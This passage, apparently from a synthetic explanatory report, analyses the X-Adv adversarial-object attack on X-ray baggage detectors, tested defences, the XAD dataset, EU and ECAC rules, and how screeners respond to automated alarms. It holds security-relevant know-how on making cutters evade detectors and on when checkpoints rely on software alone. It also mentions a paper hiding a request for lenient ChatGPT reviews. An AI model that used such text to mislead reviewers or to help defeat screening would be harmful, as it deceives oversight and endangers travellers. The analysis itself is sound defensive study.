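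Liu and colleagues ran both versions against DOAM on OPIXray with full access to the model and counted misses at a confidence threshold of 0.8. They report counts but no rates. The percentages below assume that the experiment used all 1,781 cutters in the 1,776 test images, a total added up from the class totals that Wei and colleagues published.

| Result | Untargeted | Background-targeted |
|---|---|---|
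| mAP | 23.05 | 38.82 |
| Cutters missed | 1,274 | 1,632 |
| Cutters missed (%) | 71.5 | 91.6 |
| Cutters correctly reported | 507 | 149 |

The untargeted attack lowers mAP by almost 16 points more than the background-targeted attack does. But the background-targeted attack makes the detector miss 358 more cutters and correctly report fewer than a third as many. The attacks therefore rank in opposite order on mAP and on misses, as in the example with ten knives, but here on a full test set.

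The percentages include cutters that DOAM would have missed anyway, and the text gives no miss count for unaltered scans at this threshold. That count may be large, because a threshold of 0.8 is strict. If it were 400, for example, and the attacks did not help the detector find any of those 400, the attacks would have caused 874 and 1,232 of the misses. The difference of 358 would stay the same, and it is the most reliable part of the comparison.

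### Do false boxes explain the reversal?

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The more general one is that mAP is harder to lower with a targeted attack, for which they cite *DPatch* (2018), a study of small patches that attack detectors from a corner of the picture. The citation fits poorly because the targeted attacks in *DPatch* made a detector report a chosen object, such as a television or a bicycle, instead of "background", and the paper reports a fall in Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. TOG's vanishing attack also brought mAP close to zero. A detector that finds nothing has an AP of zero whatever the attacker's goal, so a targeted attack need not leave a higher score.

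The other explanation is that the untargeted attack lowers precision by producing more high-confidence false boxes than the background-targeted attack does. Liu and colleagues support this with the distribution of correct and false boxes over confidence levels. Readers can check it independently using the published totals.

Under the untargeted attack, DOAM still reported 507 of the 1,781 cutters with a confidence above 0.8, a recall of 28.5 per cent. If there had been no false boxes above that confidence, precision there would have been 1, and each class's AP would have been at least as high as its recall. The mAP would then have been at least 28.5 if the 507 cutters were spread evenly over the classes, and at least 23.8 with the most uneven spread that the class sizes allow. The actual mAP was 23.05, so there must have been false boxes among the most confident detections, provided both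 figures come from the full test set.

Under the background-targeted attack, DOAM correctly reported only 149 cutters, or 8.4 per cent, with a confidence above 0.8. Because precision cannot exceed 1, these could add about 8 points to mAP if they were evenly spread, and 13 at most. But mAP was 38.82, so at least 26 points must have come from correct boxes with a confidence below 0.8.

The attack had lowered the confidence of many boxes without removing them. AP cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so with a low enough threshold DOAM would still have found at least 39 per cent of the cutters, averaged over the classes. The miss rate of 91.6 per cent is correct for an operator who displays only boxes above 0.8. The totals don't give the number of missed cutters that would reappear at 0.5. They also don't give the increase in false alarms, because every image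 in OPIXray contains a cutter.

The gap in mAP probably has two causes. The untargeted attack adds confident false boxes, which worsen the ranking that AP measures. The background-targeted attack leaves many correct boxes below the threshold, where they still count towards AP but do not appear on the inspector's screen.

### Misses with another label

A count of false negatives also includes cutters with a wrong label or a box that fits too loosely, so the totals of 1,274 and 1,632 may both include cutters that still had a box on them. Neither error meets Liu and colleagues' condition for a targeted success.

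This probably affects the untargeted total more. OPIXray has five classes of cutter that resemble one another, and an untargeted loss favours whichever wrong class is already most probable, which for a folding knife may well be another knife. The number of cutters with no box could therefore be well below 1,274, and the background-targeted attack's real advantage could be larger than 358. A vanishing rate like the one in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* would show how many cutters each attack left without a box.

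With that correction, X-Adv would offer the clearest available comparison of the two goals on X-ray images. Zhang and colleagues had found that requiring a "background" output made attacks on photographs of people only slightly harder, but their attacker could set pixel values directly. X-Adv suggests that an attacker who can only add objects can also steer a detector towards "background", at least in simulation.

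### The gap between the simulation and a checkpoint

Liu and colleagues tested the background-targeted attack only on simulated objects, using one detector and one image collection, with full access to the model. Their physical experiments, in both the main text and the appendix, all concern the untargeted attack and defences against it. They nevertheless write that an attacker could make an item invisible to detectors "by simply modifying our attacking loss". This is plausible, because the physical objects made for the untargeted attack kept their simulated effect when they lay in the computed positions. But the ShapeShifter stop signs show that a physical attack can produce a different error from the one its loss was designed to produce, and small movements might bring back boxes whose confidence had only just dropped below the threshold.

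The study also tested less of a commercial system than some of its wording suggests. Liu and colleagues report a successful attack on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system" in the introduction, and write in the ethics statement that "even commercial systems" can be deceived. They used a commercial scanner, but their own Faster R-CNN model stood in for the detection software, which manufacturers keep secret. It is unknown whether the software at any real checkpoint makes the same mistakes. Commercial cars resisted most published attacks on traffic signs, which is a reason not to assume that it does. The experiments also tested only the detector's output, without a human inspector looking at the scan.

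The results also do not cover all weapons. OPIXray and the printed-object tests contain only cutters, and HiXray contains mostly electronics and liquids. There are no results for guns, whose size and outline differ from a knife's, or for explosives, which some scanners detect by material rather than shape.

Several of the people who built the X-Adv attack had also worked on the detectors and test sets. X-Adv had nine authors, of whom two had worked on OPIXray and DOAM, and three on HiXray and LIM. This overlap is not improper, and it gave them a good knowledge of the detectors, but it makes an independent test more valuable. Nobody appears to have published an independent test or a later physical attack on baggage detectors. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still relied on X-Adv when they stated that state-of-the-art detectors remain vulnerable to physical attacks.

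X-ray detectors now include transformers and hybrids of transformers with older networks, according to Cani and colleagues, but X-Adv tested neither. White-box attacks on photographs have defeated detection transformers, but those attackers could change every pixel. Some newer systems also use two images of each bag, taken from different directions. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2025) reports that a second view improved detection by up to 24.7 per cent for umbrellas, a difficult class. X-Adv computes its objects for a single view. To defeat a detector that combines two views, the objects would have to mislead it from both directions, or disturb one view so badly that the other could not make up for it. No published experiment shows how much harder that is.

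## Defences tested against X-Adv

Liu and colleagues tested three defences in the study that introduced X-Adv. They trained one detector on scans with random patches, trained another on attacked scans, and built a classifier to flag scans that contain adversarial objects. Both kinds of training raised mAP under attack but left it well below its level on clean scans. The classifier looks nearly useless by one measure and excellent by another. None of these tests used the background-targeted attack.

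### Random patches in the training scans

Data augmentation makes a model less sensitive to a type of change by adding images with that change to the training set. Liu and colleagues pasted up to four plain coloured patches at random into OPIXray scans and trained DOAM on equal numbers of patched and unpatched scans. The patches have no label, so the detector learns to treat them as background and still detect the cutter. The method takes little computation because it doesn't require computing an attack.

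The defence raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.05 to 46.69, recovering 46 per cent of the accuracy that the attack had removed. On clean scans, mAP fell only from 74.06 to 73.94. Getting used to harmless clutter probably explains only part of the gain, since unoptimised objects had lowered DOAM's mAP by just 6 points. The benefit was uneven across classes. In the worst class, AP under attack rose from 4 to 17, compared with about 41 on clean scans.

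Liu and colleagues don't say whether they computed the attack again for the retrained detector or reused objects computed for the original one, so it is unclear how much of this is real protection. If they reused the objects, the test was a transfer attack, and transfer alone weakens X-Adv. An undefended DOAM had an mAP between 38.59 and 55.12 against objects computed on other detectors, and the retrained detector's 46.69 is in the middle of that range. A useful control would be to retrain DOAM without patches and test it on the same attacked scans.

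### Training on attacked scans

Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most harmful ones the training software can find. It looks for the weights that minimise

average over scans of [ maximum of L over the permitted attacks ]

where L is the usual training loss. In practice, the software computes an attack on the current version of the detector, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked scan, and repeats this with a fresh attack. The detector therefore keeps meeting attacks on its present weaknesses, which a random patch would hit only by chance.

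Liu and colleagues trained two SSD detectors in this way with a method called RobustDet. They trained one on X-Adv objects and the other on ordinary pixel attacks, which, like TOG, change the whole image slightly. The X-Adv objects used in training differed from those in the test, so the first detector could not succeed by memorising them. That detector reached an mAP of 53.47 under attack and 73.49 on clean scans, compared with 19.20 and 72.23 for SSD without a defence.

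Training a detector on pixel attacks gave it little protection against X-Adv. In one class, its AP dropped from 86.61 to 5.32 under X-Adv, whereas a detector trained on X-Adv objects scored 57.82. In another class, the two detectors scored 20.19 and 55.82. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the attacks. Training a detector to ignore faint changes across the whole image does not train it to handle a conspicuous object in one place.

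They then trained defended detectors on real scans and tested them with printed objects in a commercial scanner. The table gives mAP for both settings.

| Test | Detector | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated objects | DOAM | ordinary | 74.06 | 23.05 |
| Simulated objects | DOAM | random patches | 73.94 | 46.69 |
| Simulated objects | SSD | ordinary | 72.23 | 19.20 |
| Simulated objects | SSD | adversarial, on X-Adv | 73.49 | 53.47 |
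| Printed objects | DOAM | ordinary | 91.35 | 33.16 |
| Printed objects | DOAM | random patches | 90.57 | 51.16 |
| Printed objects | not stated | adversarial, on X-Adv | 91.12 | 59.15 |

Liu and colleagues call adversarial training on X-Adv the strongest of their defences. It probably is, but the two training methods protected different detectors in the simulated test, so the 7-point gap between them may partly reflect the detectors. Random patches recovered less of the lost mAP on the real scanner (31 per cent) than in simulation. With adversarial training, APs under attack on the scanner ranged from 17.54 to 89.18 across classes. A buyer who saw only the average of 59.15 would not know that the detector still failed badly on one type of cutter.

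### A classifier that flags attacked scans

The third defence leaves the detector unchanged and adds a second model to flag scans that contain adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to separate clean scans from scans attacked with MeshAdv, one of the older attacks in their comparison. They then tested it on X-Adv, which was not in its training data.

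| Image collection | Training attacks computed on | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | DOAM | 62.66 | 97.99 |
| OPIXray | LIM | 56.66 | 96.53 |
| HiXray | DOAM | 76.73 | 97.95 |
| HiXray | LIM | 74.72 | 98.91 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier "fails to generalize", and their conference slides state that such classifiers "cannot reach high accuracy". The accuracy column supports them, since random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy if half the test scans were attacked, but the AUC column does not fit that conclusion.

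The classifier gives each scan a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Accuracy is the share of scans it sorts correctly at that threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked scan scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent here too.

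Suppose five clean scans score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, and five attacked scans score 0.06, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags one attacked scan and misses four, for an accuracy of 60 per cent. But the attacked scan scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one clean and one attacked scan, so the AUC is 96 per cent. Moving the threshold to 0.15 raises accuracy to 90 per cent without retraining.

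The published AUCs guarantee that better thresholds exist for the test scans, provided both measures come from the same scans. The curve behind the AUC plots the share of attacked scans flagged against the share of clean scans flagged, with one point for each threshold. Let J be the largest difference between the two shares. The area under the curve is then at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, which gives

J ≥ 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUC))

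If the AUC is 0.9653, J is at least 0.74. The average of the accuracies on attacked and clean scans is (1 + J)/2, so it is at least 87 per cent at some threshold. For an AUC of 0.9799, it is at least 90 per cent at some threshold.

Liu and colleagues are therefore right about the classifier at the threshold they used, but its ability to rank attacked scans above clean ones carried over from MeshAdv to X-Adv. An operator could set a new threshold using only clean scans, such as the score that 1 per cent of them exceed. The AUC does not measure how many attacked scans the classifier would catch at that threshold. Even 90 per cent accuracy on both clean and attacked scans would mean 100 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless bags.

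The classifier may also have achieved its high AUC by learning to recognise simulated objects, or added objects of any kind, instead of adversarial ones, because software had drawn objects into the attacked scans but not the clean ones. Testing it on scans with unoptimised objects would have checked this, but Liu and colleagues report no such control. They tested the other two defences with printed objects, but not the classifier.

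### XAD, a collection of attacked scans

Liu and colleagues published XAD, the Physical-world X-ray Attack Dataset, so that others could test defences without printing anything. It contains 4,537 training scans and 1,050 test scans from a commercial machine, with four classes of cutter. Two groups of annotators labelled each image and a third group checked the labels.

The training scans are all clean. For the test set, staff packed 210 arrangements of luggage and scanned each one five times, first without adversarial objects and then at four levels of attack, each with more printed objects than the last. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.74 on the clean scans to 72.98, 50.10, 30.83 and 27.50. Because the luggage stays the same across levels, a defender can attribute a lost detection to the added objects and not to a harder bag. The levels also show whether a defence fails gradually or suddenly.

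XAD is limited as a test of defences. It has no scans with harmless objects in place of the adversarial ones, so the effect of optimisation can't be separated from the effect of clutter. Every training scan contains a cutter, and the test scans have 210 labelled cutters for 210 arrangements, so XAD is of little use for measuring false alarms on harmless bags. The printed objects are also fixed, so a detector that does well on them has been tested only against objects designed to fool another model, which is easier than detecting cutters among objects designed to fool the detector itself.

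The published counts for XAD's training scans are also inconsistent. A breakdown by number of cutters adds up to 4,327, which is 210 fewer than the stated total, and there are exactly 210 clean test scans. The match may be a coincidence, but anyone who uses XAD should check that no clean test scan is also in the training set, since an overlap would inflate the clean score.

Liu and colleagues also shared their results and defences with two companies that provide X-ray inspection and an airport checkpoint that uses it. They write that they helped these organisations take a first step towards more robust detection software through adversarial training, but they report no results from that training.

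### Misses, the background loss and an informed attacker

All the scores for defended detectors are mAP, which a defence can raise without helping the detector find more weapons. In the example with ten knives, a defence that removed only attack A's false boxes would raise the AP from 0.10 to 0.50, but the detector would still miss five knives. Training with random patches could raise mAP partly in this way, because it teaches the detector to treat added shapes as background. Liu and colleagues counted missed cutters for the undefended DOAM but not for the defended version, which would have taken little extra work.

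They also did not run the background-targeted attack on a defended detector, although it had caused more misses than the untargeted one. Adversarial training exposes the detector to attacks that raise the ordinary training loss, as untargeted attacks do. Some of the protection should carry over to the background-targeted attack, since both attacks lower the score of the correct class. A defender could also add the background loss to the training. Nobody appears to have tested either defence against this attack on X-ray scans.

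The third omission is an adaptive attack, which *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) defines as one where the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. Here, the attacker would look for objects that mislead the detector and also get a low score from the classifier. *Fortify the Guardian* trains its own attack classifier on small everyday images optimised to fool both that classifier and the model it protects. *X-Detect* (2023), a defence for cameras in shops, is also tested against adaptive attacks, and reports separately how many attacked images it flags and how many clean ones it lets through. Neither paper used X-ray scans. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their classifier with adversarial training, but report no test of this.

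### Newer defences for cameras

Adaptive tests can completely change how effective a defence appears. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with a dozen others on person detection, computing every attack with full knowledge of the defence. The three attacks were the printed patch of Thys and colleagues, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which both cover a person's clothing with a pattern. The table gives the AP50 of Faster R-CNN for people.

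| Defence | Printed patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS, which suppresses suspected patches | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Jedi, which masks suspected patches | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training on pixel attacks | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Filters that look for a patch gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, and LGS did worse against the patch than no defence. Adversarial training worked better, though the benefit depended on the detector. Even training on pixel attacks raised AP under AdvTexture from 0.2 to 30.5, whereas Liu and colleagues had found such training of little use against X-Adv. But with DN-DETR, a detection transformer, the same training left AP at 0.0 under AdvTexture and 0.1 under AdvCaT.

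PBCAT trains the detector on images altered in two ways. It places a patch at a random spot on about half of the objects, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change would harm detection most. It also adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. Training on complete patches alone gave APs of 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8 against the three attacks, about the same as no defence. Adding the faint perturbation raised them to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5, and selecting squares by gradient raised them further. PBCAT lowered AP on unaltered photographs only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4.

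The obvious experiment for baggage detectors is to train them on added objects and pixel attacks together, but Li and colleagues tested photographs, rendered scenes and a few videos, not X-ray scans. *TRACE*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, also argues that conventional adversarial training often overfits to particular patches, and it fine-tunes detectors to separate the effect of a patch from that of the object. Its abstract mentions no X-ray test.

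Adversarial training can also make a detector report people who aren't there. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, a preprint from July 2026, that an adversarial pattern in the training images nearly always appears on a person, so the detector may start to treat the pattern itself as a sign of a person. This improves its score under attack but causes false positives on patterns alone. After one form of adversarial training, the false positive rate on patterns without a person was 46.9 per cent.

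Huang and colleagues' method, InsCAT, brings the detector's internal features for an attacked person closer to those for the same person without the pattern, and pushes them away from the features for the pattern alone. The false positive rate fell to 7.3 per cent. Average AP under eight attack patterns was 82.3 on rendered street scenes, 11.1 points above the best competing method. In tests with printed garments, the false positive rate was 1.8 per cent. They report no results on X-ray scans.

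The problem they describe could affect X-ray detectors too. During adversarial training on X-Adv, the adversarial objects always lie near a cutter, so a detector could learn to report a cutter whenever such an object appears. Part of the score of 53.47 could come from this shortcut. Scans of harmless bags containing adversarial objects would expose it, but OPIXray has none because every scan in it contains a cutter.

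### Robustness claims for newer X-ray detectors

Papers on X-ray detectors often use "robust" to mean something other than resistance to attack. In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) introduced the STCray collection and trained a model on it to locate threats and answer questions about scans. They report that the model generalises better than earlier ones to scans from other sources. That is valuable for an airport with several types of scanner, but it does not show that the model can resist an attacker who searches for its weaknesses, and the paper's abstract mentions no attacked scans.

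*MIX-based Foreground and Background Patch Augmentation Guided by Physics and Material Properties*, also from 2026, is closer to the random-patch defence. It alters training scans in ways that follow the physics of X-ray imaging, because common methods are said to distort materials and thickness unnaturally. Its stated aim is to make up for scarce training data, and the abstract mentions no test under adversarial attack, but more realistic patches might protect better against X-Adv than plain coloured ones.

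Hossain and colleagues make the most explicit claim about robustness. They list adversarial perturbations among the weaknesses of existing detectors and include a robustness term in the training loss of CRaFT-XDet. But they report no score on attacked scans, and their tests of individual components don't cover that term. They train with blur, noise and random masking, and check stability by masking random regions after training. Random changes are a poor substitute for an attack, since unoptimised objects harmed detection far less than X-Adv's optimised ones.

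There are other reasons to be cautious about the manuscript. Hossain and colleagues report an mAP of 81.7 on HiXray for a model trained only on SIXray, but they do not explain how a model trained on guns, knives and tools could recognise HiXray's laptops and cosmetics. The text also contains a request for only minor comments if a reviewer uploads it to ChatGPT.

XAD has been available since 2023, and testing a detector on its 840 attacked scans requires no printer or scanner, but no later defence appears to have a published score on it.

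## What a missed detection means at an airport checkpoint

The attacks and defences described so far concern only the detector's output. At an airport, the detector is one part of a process that also includes other automatic checks, hand searches and inspectors who examine the scans, whom aviation rules call screeners. The consequences of a missed knife depend mainly on whether a screener looks at the scan when the detector reports nothing.

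### The software and its test

Aviation authorities call this kind of detector an automated prohibited items detection system, or APIDS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires APIDS software to detect prohibited items in baggage and signal them with an alarm. For cabin baggage, an airport may use APIDS only together with an explosive detection system, a scanner that raises its own alarm when it finds explosive material. The same bag therefore gets one automatic check for explosives and another for items such as knives.

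The regulation creates three standards for APIDS but leaves the detailed requirements to a separate decision, so it does not itself set a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms. For explosives, it says that detection must not depend on the shape, position or orientation of the material, and that the scanner must also raise an alarm when an item prevents it from detecting explosives. The regulation has no such rule for APIDS, though the separate decision may.

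The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation, coordinates the laboratory tests. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes how test centres measure equipment against shared performance standards. Six countries contribute to the programme, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and the US Transportation Security Administration joined as an associate in June 2025. Equipment that meets a standard is automatically eligible for EU approval, but ECAC stresses that a pass is not itself an approval or certification, which only the national authorities can give. Manufacturers and the trade press are less careful with these terms. For example, Bielby (2026) uses the word "certification" in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*.

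APIDS are new to this programme. ECAC's *Technical Task Force discusses testing methodology for prohibited item detection* (2022) records that experts were still preparing a common test method in June 2022. ECAC's list, updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026), contains two programs, one by SeeTrue and one by Smiths Detection. Both meet Standard 1, and the earlier result dates from January 2026. Both run on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which reconstruct a bag in three dimensions from X-ray measurements at many angles. Each result applies only to the listed combination of scanner, algorithm version and trays. ECAC's public pages do not mention tests with adversarial objects.

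### Which images a screener sees

In the EU, the effect of a missed detection depends on the type of scanner. A screener must view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. For an explosive detection system, the 2023 regulation requires that each image be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" APIDS software. A screener must resolve any alarm the software raises, but if it raises none, the airport may let the bag through without anyone looking at the image.

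Machine-only clearance predates the term APIDS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the 2023 regulation amends, accepted analysis by "auto clear software" in place of a screener, including for ordinary X-ray equipment. The 2023 wording is stricter because it allows this only with explosive detection systems. The amended 2015 regulation is still in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 22 March 2026.

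ECAC calls the newer arrangement "Image on Alarm". In February 2026, a month after the first software had passed the test, it announced that its technical experts would write a concept paper on the arrangement for its security handbook (ECAC, 2026). Manufacturers describe the arrangement as ready for use. Smiths Detection advertises "true alarm-only viewing", in which operators skip the routine review of images, and SeeTrue makes a similar claim for its own software. In an earlier release about the same product's German certification, Smiths Detection had called alarm-only viewing an ambition.

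European rules therefore permit both arrangements, and suitable software exists. Neither the regulation nor ECAC's list shows at how many checkpoints screeners have stopped viewing every image. The manufacturers' statements are good evidence of what they sell, but not of how airports use it.

The planned concept paper also covers threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into scans of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports use this to counter people's tendency to miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare. It also gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure their performance. If screeners see only images with alarms, airports have to rethink the method, because inserting a fictional knife into a bag that the detection software had cleared would show screeners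 an image they would not normally see.

### The same attack with and without a screener

Let m be the probability that the detector misses a knife and h the probability that a screener misses a knife that carries no mark. Assume that a marked knife always leads to a search that finds it, and that the screener's errors are independent of the detector's. Then the overall miss rates are

screener views every image: m · h

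screener views only alarms: m

Suppose an attack raises m from 10 to 70 per cent, and h is 30 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 bags that each contain a knife. The numbers are invented.

| Knives missed per 1,000 | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| By the detector | 100 | 700 |
| Overall, if a screener views every image | 30 | 210 |
| Overall, if a screener views only alarms | 100 | 700 |

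The attack multiplies the misses by seven in both arrangements, from 3 to 21 per cent when a screener views everything and from 10 to 70 per cent otherwise. That screener misses fewer knives without the attack, so the attack gets an additional 180 of every 1,000 knives through, instead of 600.

Alarm-only viewing can look attractive in this calculation. A screener working without the software would miss 300 of the 1,000 knives, while the software alone would miss 100 if nobody attacked it. If a share q of the people carrying knives used the attack, the software alone would miss 10 + 60q per cent on average, which reaches 30 per cent only when q is one third. An airport that expects few sophisticated attackers could therefore conclude that the software is the better choice. But this average gives all carriers equal weight, and someone who prepares an attack on the detector may well be more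 dangerous than someone who forgot a pocket knife. The comparison also leaves out the option of using the software and having a screener view every image, which misses fewer knives than either alone for any q.

The explosives scanner provides a little extra protection, because the regulation requires airports that use APIDS to screen a bag again with an additional method when the scanner raises an alarm. If the scanner gave false alarms on 5 per cent of bags, whether or not they contained a knife, and the second check always found the knife, the 700 misses would fall to 665.

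A screener can catch a knife that the detector misses only if the knife is visible in the image, as it is in X-Adv. A 2026 study of millimetre-wave imaging concerns the image itself, which people also rely on, but its evidence comes from simulation based on measured signals.

### A wrong label can still lead to a search

None of the 700 misses in the example raised an alarm. A count may also include knives that the detector found but mislabelled, and these have different consequences at a checkpoint. The regulation requires screeners to resolve every APIDS alarm to reasonably ensure that no prohibited article gets through, with no exception for a box with the wrong label.

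Suppose that the software labels 300 of the 700 missed knives as another prohibited item, and that every such box leads to a search. Then only 400 knives raise no alarm. Overall misses fall from 210 to 120 if a screener views every image, and from 700 to 400 if a screener views only alarms. The label matters much more in the second case, because a person sees the image only if there is an alarm of some kind. An attacker would need a background-targeted attack, or a label that the software treats as harmless.

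A box does not automatically lead to a search, however. The regulation requires a resolution that satisfies the screener, who may dismiss a box after studying the image. If screeners wrongly dismissed a fifth of the 300 mislabelled boxes, another 60 knives would get through in either arrangement.

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of handling alarms from explosives scanners. In one, the screener judges the alarm on the screen. In the other, which they call automated decision, the alarm sends the bag to a further check. They concluded that airports should consider this second method. Automated decision removes only the screener's power to dismiss an alarm, unlike machine-only clearance, in which the machine can clear a bag that nobody has looked at.

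### False boxes and missed knives

False boxes elsewhere in the bag may also affect a screener. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with professional screeners from an international airport. They call an alarm a "miscue" when it marks the wrong place on an image that contains a real target elsewhere. Untargeted attacks that add false boxes can produce miscues.

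The analysis covers 99 screeners, each of whom examined 534 realistic colour images with a simulated explosives scanner marking suspicious areas. There were 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. Screeners had 15 seconds per image, and they had to click on the object they considered a threat. In every group, the simulated scanner marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. The groups differed in where the incorrect alarms appeared:

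| Group | Harmless bags | Bags with a gun | Bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Both groups of screeners who had miscues found fewer knives than those who had only false alarms. Huegli and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percentage points, which they consider substantial for security. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was less clear. The researchers suggest that a screener may stop searching after dealing with the marked area.

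That explanation does not fit the results perfectly. Only 8 of the 32 knife images had a miscue in the mixed group, compared with 16 in the miscue group, yet the mixed group did no better on knives. If the harm came only from distraction on the marked images, it should have been about half as large in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscue group learned to look for a second object after an incorrect alarm, while the mixed group's inconsistent errors made this harder to learn. Each group had around 33 people, so differences between the screeners could also explain part of the result.

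The effect of a false alarm depends on who resolves it. If a screener judges it on the screen, a false box can make them miss a knife beside it. If every alarm leads to a hand search, the search may find the knife. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second check and having screeners still inspect the images for other threats. ECAC's *Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities* (2026) reports that its members considered research into the side effects of errors by automated alarms.

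### What screeners do when the aid is silent

The estimate of 21 per cent assumes that screeners stay just as attentive when the detector raises no alarm. Strictly, h should be the probability that the screener misses a knife given that the detector has missed it, which can differ from the ordinary miss rate for two reasons. Some knives are hard for both to detect, for instance when other objects overlap them heavily. Screeners who trust the software may also search less thoroughly when it raises no alarm. If this trust raised h from 30 to 50 per cent, the attack would get 350 knives past the checkpoint instead of 210. If h reached 100 per cent, screeners who viewed every image would catch no more knives than screeners who viewed only the images that raised an alarm.

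An attack changes the first of these reasons. Without an attacker, the knives that a detector misses are probably harder than average for people to spot too. Under X-Adv, the detector also misses many knives that it would otherwise have found. These remain visible, so screeners may have a better chance of spotting them than they do with ordinary misses. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing X-Adv's scans to screeners.

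Huegli and colleagues' results for bombs provide a rough value for h. Their simulated scanner did not mark 16 of the 64 bombs, but screeners found between 90 and 93 per cent of all bombs, depending on the group. To reach those totals, they must have found at least 10 to 12 of the 16 unmarked bombs, even if they found all 48 marked ones. Screeners therefore missed at most 28 per cent of the unmarked bombs in the best group and 40 per cent in the worst. The true rate is lower if they overlooked or dismissed any of the marked bombs.

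The invented 30 per cent is therefore of a plausible size, but the results do not test independence. No group worked without the aid, so they cannot show whether screeners were less careful when it raised no alarm. The screeners also had good reason to keep looking, since they knew that the aid missed bombs and made false alarms, and they rated their trust in it at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, by Chavaillaz and others, includes both students and professional screeners, but it cannot test independence either because, as Huegli and colleagues point out, its aid never missed a target.

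*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) compared how beginners screened bags with and without an automatic aid. The analysis covered 45 people who each judged 240 grey-scale scans, half of them with the aid's recommendation. Half the bags contained a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered small parts of each image with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they had searched. The aid showed either a red warning or a green sign with the words "no threat", but did not mark a location. It was right in 85 per cent of cases.

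Participants stopped searching harmless bags earlier when they had the aid. Without it, they uncovered 22 percentage points more of the image in harmless bags than in bags with a weapon, and took 2.8 seconds longer. With the aid, these differences fell to 18 points and 2.3 seconds. Stopping early would raise h, because a bag gets the same green sign as a harmless one when an attack makes the detector miss the weapon.

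Participants did not miss measurably more weapons with the aid. The published averages imply that they recognised about 90 per cent of the weapons with or without it. Overall accuracy fell from 88.3 per cent without the aid to 86.3 per cent with it because participants did worse on harmless bags, on which the aid often gave false alarms. The aid itself missed only two weapons per participant, too few for Rieger and colleagues to analyse separately. The experiment therefore shows that participants searched for less time after a green sign, but not how many weapons people overlook because of it.

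Viewing time had a larger effect than the aid. Participants with ten seconds per image correctly identified 94.3 per cent of the bags with weapons, compared with 83.9 per cent for those with five seconds. This supports alarm-only viewing in one respect, since a screener who sees fewer images could spend longer on each. But the extra time would help only with bags that raise an alarm, because the screener never sees images of the others.

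Research on other kinds of automation gives more reason to doubt independence. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, reviews evidence that people monitor highly reliable systems less well. In one study it cites, people noticed more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Screeners who trust an APIDS because it performs well every day may therefore be less likely to catch an item that an attack hides from it.

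Targets are rarer at real checkpoints than in either experiment, which probably raises h further. They appeared in 24 per cent of Huegli and colleagues' images and in half of those used by Rieger and colleagues. Huegli and colleagues put the share at airports at about 2 to 4 per cent, even with projected threats and covert tests, and expect miscues to do more harm under such conditions. I therefore don't treat 21 per cent as a forecast. It is closer to a lower estimate if trust and the rarity of targets have the larger effect, and to an upper estimate if people can easily see the attacked items.

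Graded alarms might help. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, on security checks in subways, compares a simple "danger" or "safe" signal with a four-level scale and with automated decisions. X-Adv's background-targeted attack left many correct boxes with a confidence below the threshold of 0.8. With a simple alarm, the screener would see none of these detections, whereas a scale with intermediate levels could still give a weak warning. The scale would also produce more warnings about harmless bags, and people learn to ignore alarms when many are false.

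### From research models to installed software

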